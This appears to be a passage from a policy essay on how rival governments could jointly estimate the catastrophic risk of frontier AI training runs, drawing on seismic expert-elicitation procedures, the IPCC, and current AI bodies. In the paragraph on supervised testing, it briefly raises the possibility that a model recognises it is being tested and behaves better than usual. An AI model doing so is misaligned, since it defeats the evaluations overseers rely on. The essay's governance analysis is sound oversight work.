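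The committee wanted experts to agree on how to describe their disagreement. It distinguished four kinds of consensus. Experts might all believe the same value, all believe the same probability distribution, agree that a combined distribution represents their panel, or agree that it represents the scientific community as a whole. Budnitz and colleagues aim for the last kind, which they consider potentially the easiest to reach. Two geologists who disagree about a fault can still agree that about 60% of informed specialists take one side and 40% the other.

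This aim helps with extreme opinions. In one study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the standard scale of damage, would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would have given his view a fifth of the total weight. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking the panel, including the expert, how many other specialists share his view. If they all agree that only one specialist in a hundred holds it, the integrator can give it a weight of 1%. In the invented example above, that would lower the mean from one in 500 to about one in 9,000.

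The integrator must document such decisions and defend the result as her own. Independent reviewers follow the work from the start, and a study's review is incomplete under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide until they have written a closing letter. The National Academies' reviewers thought the committee's most important message was that a good study depends on choosing experts carefully and running their discussions well. Whoever picks the integrator therefore has a great deal of power.

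Engineers have used the procedure for more than 20 years, so it can at least produce estimates that a regulator will accept. Acceptance doesn't show that the estimates are right, and large earthquakes are too rare to test them against.

### Using the procedure on a training run

With AI, the hard part would be deciding who belongs to the informed community. Suppose that part of the community puts the risk from a training run at 10% and everyone else puts it at one in a million. If the limit is one in 1,000 and the integrator uses the mean, the run exceeds the limit once about 1% of the community holds the higher view. The lone seismologist might admit that nobody agreed with him, but a researcher who expects an AI catastrophe can name many colleagues who agree with her, and so can one who thinks the danger is negligible.

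Budnitz and colleagues count people as informed if they have the right training and experience and know the specific issue in depth. A government that wanted a training run approved could argue that only people who build frontier models meet this standard. Its rival could reply that those people have a conflict of interest because they are paid to build the models.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now words the aim slightly differently. The 1997 report said a study should represent what the larger informed community would conclude, but the 2018 guide says it should capture the range of "technically defensible interpretations". For AI, the newer wording would let an integrator weigh arguments instead of counting the people who hold them. It would also give her more discretion, and a government that disliked her decision would readily point that out.

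The procedure produces a range of probabilities, and somebody still has to decide what to do with it. Budnitz and colleagues warn against giving a decision-maker only the mean when experts are very unsure of the true rate. In one of their examples, there is a 40% chance that an event's true rate is once in 100 years and a 60% chance that it is once in 1,000 years. The mean rate is about once in 217 years, which would satisfy a limit of once in 200 years, even though there is a 40% chance that the true rate is twice the limit.

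The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed American reactors and could decide which estimate of the hazard to accept, though it was hardly neutral because it had paid for the Livermore study. No agency has that authority over the United States and China, so either could reject the integrator's result.

States could still copy how the committee was set up. A regulator and an industry body with rival studies paid for it together, and neither had to admit that its own study was wrong. Two governments could jointly sponsor a procedure for estimating AI risk before either had a training run under review.

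They would have to make it much faster, because Budnitz and colleagues hoped that results would stay stable for five to ten years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for updating studies might help. Analysts do a quick Level 1 study with the new evidence, compare it with the old result, and decide whether to replace the old study or revise only the part that has changed. An AI body could do one large study of frontier training and a small one for each application, as long as new models resembled those in the large study.

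### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known attempt to give rival governments a shared account of a scientific risk. Its member governments and observer organisations nominate scientists as authors, and a bureau that the governments elect chooses among the nominees. The authors review published research instead of doing new studies.

Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) use one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree. Readers can therefore tell a well-supported estimate from a guess, which they couldn't do from a percentage alone.

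The likelihood scale would be little use for a strict limit on AI. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it could describe a risk of one in 200 or one in a billion. Drafters could easily add lower terms, but scientists would find it as hard to agree on which term to use as to agree on a number.

The work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on ice sheets is the closest parallel to AI, because the largest rises in sea level depend on processes that nobody has observed on that scale. In its 2007 report, the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow, which the panel considered too poorly understood to include, so readers could easily mistake 59 centimetres for a worst case.

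The IPCC report *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis* used structured expert judgment as one source of evidence on the ice sheets. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of sea-level rise of 63 centimetres to just over a metre by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. The report thus warned coastal planners about the higher figure without assigning it a probability.

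An AI panel could write a similar sentence about a training run, saying with low confidence that it could not rule out a catastrophe. Governments that disagreed completely about the risk might all sign this statement of the science, but only because it does not say how likely a catastrophe is. The statement would be enough to stop the run under a rule that prohibits whatever has not been shown to be safe, but it would not settle whether the risk was below a limit of one in 1,000.

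Governments also approve the panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists can reject wording that contradicts the full report, but they can't force governments to keep a finding in the summary. In 2014, governments meeting in Berlin removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the full report. Line-by-line approval helps because a government can't easily disown a sentence it has accepted. But a company's home state could block a sentence saying that the company's training run exceeded the limit.

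Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC for AI, which would compare different risk models built by independent teams and report an overall view. They also thought that consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates, and that the IPCC had understated the pace of climate change. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI panel to face similar pressures, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to make their systems look safe. They treat this as a problem of political design at least as much as of method. A panel needs distance from governments to resist the pressure, but governments are more likely to accept the findings of a panel they belong to.

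### What exists for AI

By late 2026 several international arrangements for AI cover parts of this work:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the experts | Access to unreleased models | What it can issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, who assembled the writers; governments nominate advisers | None of its own | A review of the evidence |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None of its own | A yearly report that does not prescribe policy |
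| National AI safety institutes | Each government hires its own staff | Some, by agreement with companies | Test results |
| US–China dialogue | No expert group known | None known | Whatever both governments agree to |

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, leads it. Government nominees comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say, so no state can delete a sentence. This independence also means that states aren't bound by the report. TIME reported that the United States withheld its support from the second full edition, published in February 2026.

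Bengio's team could publish a probability of catastrophe but has not. The first full edition of its report, from January 2025, treated methods for quantifying AI risk as immature. It recorded that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This is a fair description of the disagreement, and it resembles what the earthquake committee asked its integrators for. An approval body would also need to know how many experts hold each view and how probable each group thinks loss of control is.

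The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may have the same nationality, so the countries that train most frontier models can't fill the panel with their own experts. The panel's main task is to summarize existing research each year, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. It could presumably include a range of probabilities in a summary, as the IPCC does, but it has no authority to approve or refuse anything.

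A yearly report would also come too late for many decisions. The workshop participants thought modellers should revise a risk estimate after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. With 20 frontier runs a year, a body that waited for the annual report to update its estimate would review an average of 20 applications between editions.

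National AI safety institutes are the only candidates in the table that regularly test models themselves. One institute could start without all ten governments and the European Union agreeing first. Britain's institute ran the cyberattack tests on Claude and GPT models, and it has tested some models before their release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Several institutes, including the American one, formed an international network in 2024 and have tested some models together. This is good preparation for settling disputes, because the testers can find out whether a different result comes from the model or from how they ran the test.

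The institutes publish how models behave in tests, and it would take several more steps to get from those results to the probability of a catastrophe. They also depend on their governments for money and on companies for access to models. China is not in the network, although it set up its own counterpart in 2025. A finding by the American institute that an American model was safe would therefore do little to persuade Beijing, even if the test was good.

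The US–China dialogue includes the two governments whose agreement matters most. Axios reported that after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". So far it seems to involve officials rather than scientists. The two governments could use it to agree on a procedure for estimating risk and on who would run it, but neither has said that it wants this.

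### Who should set the limit and who should check

On the scale from −2 to 2, the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so (−0.42). They were neutral about the two setting thresholds together (−0.03) and preferred panels that would also include academics, civil society and people affected by the risks (1.08).

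Survey respondents preferred accredited outside organisations (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system has crossed a threshold. Of the survey's 98 statements, they gave the most support to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

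These answers fit the distinction between judging how much risk is acceptable and estimating how much risk there is. A mixed panel makes sense for choosing a limit, because people without technical knowledge still have a stake in how much risk they bear, but it makes less sense for estimating the risk of a particular run. Some respondents doubted that the public could contribute much to technical questions, and support for input from the public (0.66) was weaker than for input from any other group.

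The survey is less informative about what rival states would accept. About two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, and the organisers recruited many of them through an expert network run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that does not include China. The respondents wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14), but the organisers did not ask them whether they would accept the judgment of experts chosen by a rival government.

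Some of the workshop participants thought that developers should produce at least a basic risk model, which outside evaluators could then challenge using their own information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. An evaluator that helped to design a company's safeguards would be judging its own work, and one that hoped for another contract would have a reason to be lenient.

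One proposal is to draw evaluators from a pool and study random assignment. If one of 12 qualified evaluators is lenient, a company that can choose will get that one every time, while random assignment gives it a one-in-12 chance. Random assignment helps less when the pool itself is biased. If ten of the 12 evaluators are American, a Chinese developer has a five-in-six chance of drawing an American. Two governments could divide the pool equally, or each could strike out a few names before the draw, as lawyers do with some juries and arbitrators.

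The workshop also made the point that a risk model's design should depend on its intended use. A body that applies a limit fixed in advance needs simple models that give the same answer whoever runs them. Researchers exploring new dangers can use more elaborate ones. This is a reason to keep the scientific panels separate from the approval body. A panel that explores every plausible danger will often change its mind, but an applicant needs to know beforehand how the approval body will calculate the risk.

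### When one side holds the evidence

The earthquake teams disagreed about what the record meant, but neither team owned it. Climate scientists in different countries can also compare their models with shared measurements. But the most useful evidence about a frontier model is usually inside the company training it. This evidence includes internal test results, safeguard failures, attempted thefts and the unfinished model. The company wants approval, and its home state may want the economic or military advantage. A rival state may want the training run stopped, and would also learn a lot from the evidence.

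Aviation has a milder version of this problem. Its monitoring agencies depend on countries to report their own mistakes, but a country gives away no valuable technology by reporting a pilot's error, whereas a company might do so by letting foreign inspectors examine a frontier model.

A company could mislead a body without falsifying any results. Suppose its safeguards fail in five of 50 tests, or 10%. If it submits only the 45 successes, a body applying the rule of three would conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 7%. To prevent this, the body could require companies to register each test before running it and to submit every result. It could then count missing results as failures.

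But counting missing evidence against the applicant would give a rival state another way to block an application, even for a safe model. The rival could demand material that it knew the home state would never release, such as the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance on a list of required evidence, and each would try to leave off whatever its own companies most wanted to protect.

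Jackson and colleagues report support among participants for sharing evidence in tiers. Everyone would see the general conclusions, but only trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and the numbers behind them. Participants thought that sharing a risk model's structure (which steps it includes and how they connect) would often be more useful and less dangerous than sharing its exact values. A diagram showing that a safeguard matters would help reviewers find what the developer had overlooked, without giving an attacker a detailed account of how to defeat the safeguard.

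Rival states would find it hard to agree on who can be trusted to see the detailed evidence. If inspectors need a security clearance from the company's home state, that state can exclude anyone likely to find a problem. If the other state chooses the inspectors, the home state will suspect some of them of spying. A government that can see only the general conclusions has to take them on trust, although the body was created because the states did not trust each other.

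Inspectors could learn a good deal without taking the model away. Both governments could agree on a set of tests, and the company could run them on its own computers while inspectors from each side watched. Only the results would leave the building. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the model's files and check later that the company was using the same version. This works best for capability tests, such as the simulated cyberattack. It would not reveal whether the model had recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or what failures had happened before the inspectors arrived.

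For those, the body would depend on people inside companies being willing to report them. The workshop participants noted that a developer that discloses a danger before fixing it may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation, so they suggested legal protection for good-faith reports. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an answer to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. NASA collects the reports but does not regulate airlines. An AI version would need a host that both Washington and Beijing trusted, and even then a state could forbid its companies to report anything it considered secret. Companies would probably have doubts too, since the survey's private-sector respondents were much less enthusiastic than the others about telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5, against 1.33).

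Even if both governments saw the same evidence, they might need someone to break a tie. Suppose each appoints a panel, and the panels put the risk on opposite sides of the limit. If one estimate above the limit is enough to stop a training run, each state can stop the other's companies, but if it takes two, each state can protect its own. In international arbitration, the two sides often avoid this kind of deadlock by each choosing one member of a tribunal and having those two choose a third.

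The same arrangement could produce an integrator for AI, since the earthquake committee expected the job to take two or three people. The governments could fill the three places before any company applied, while neither government knew whose training run would come first. But the third member could see only as much of a company's evidence as the company's home state allowed, and a government that lost the vote could still tell its company to go ahead.
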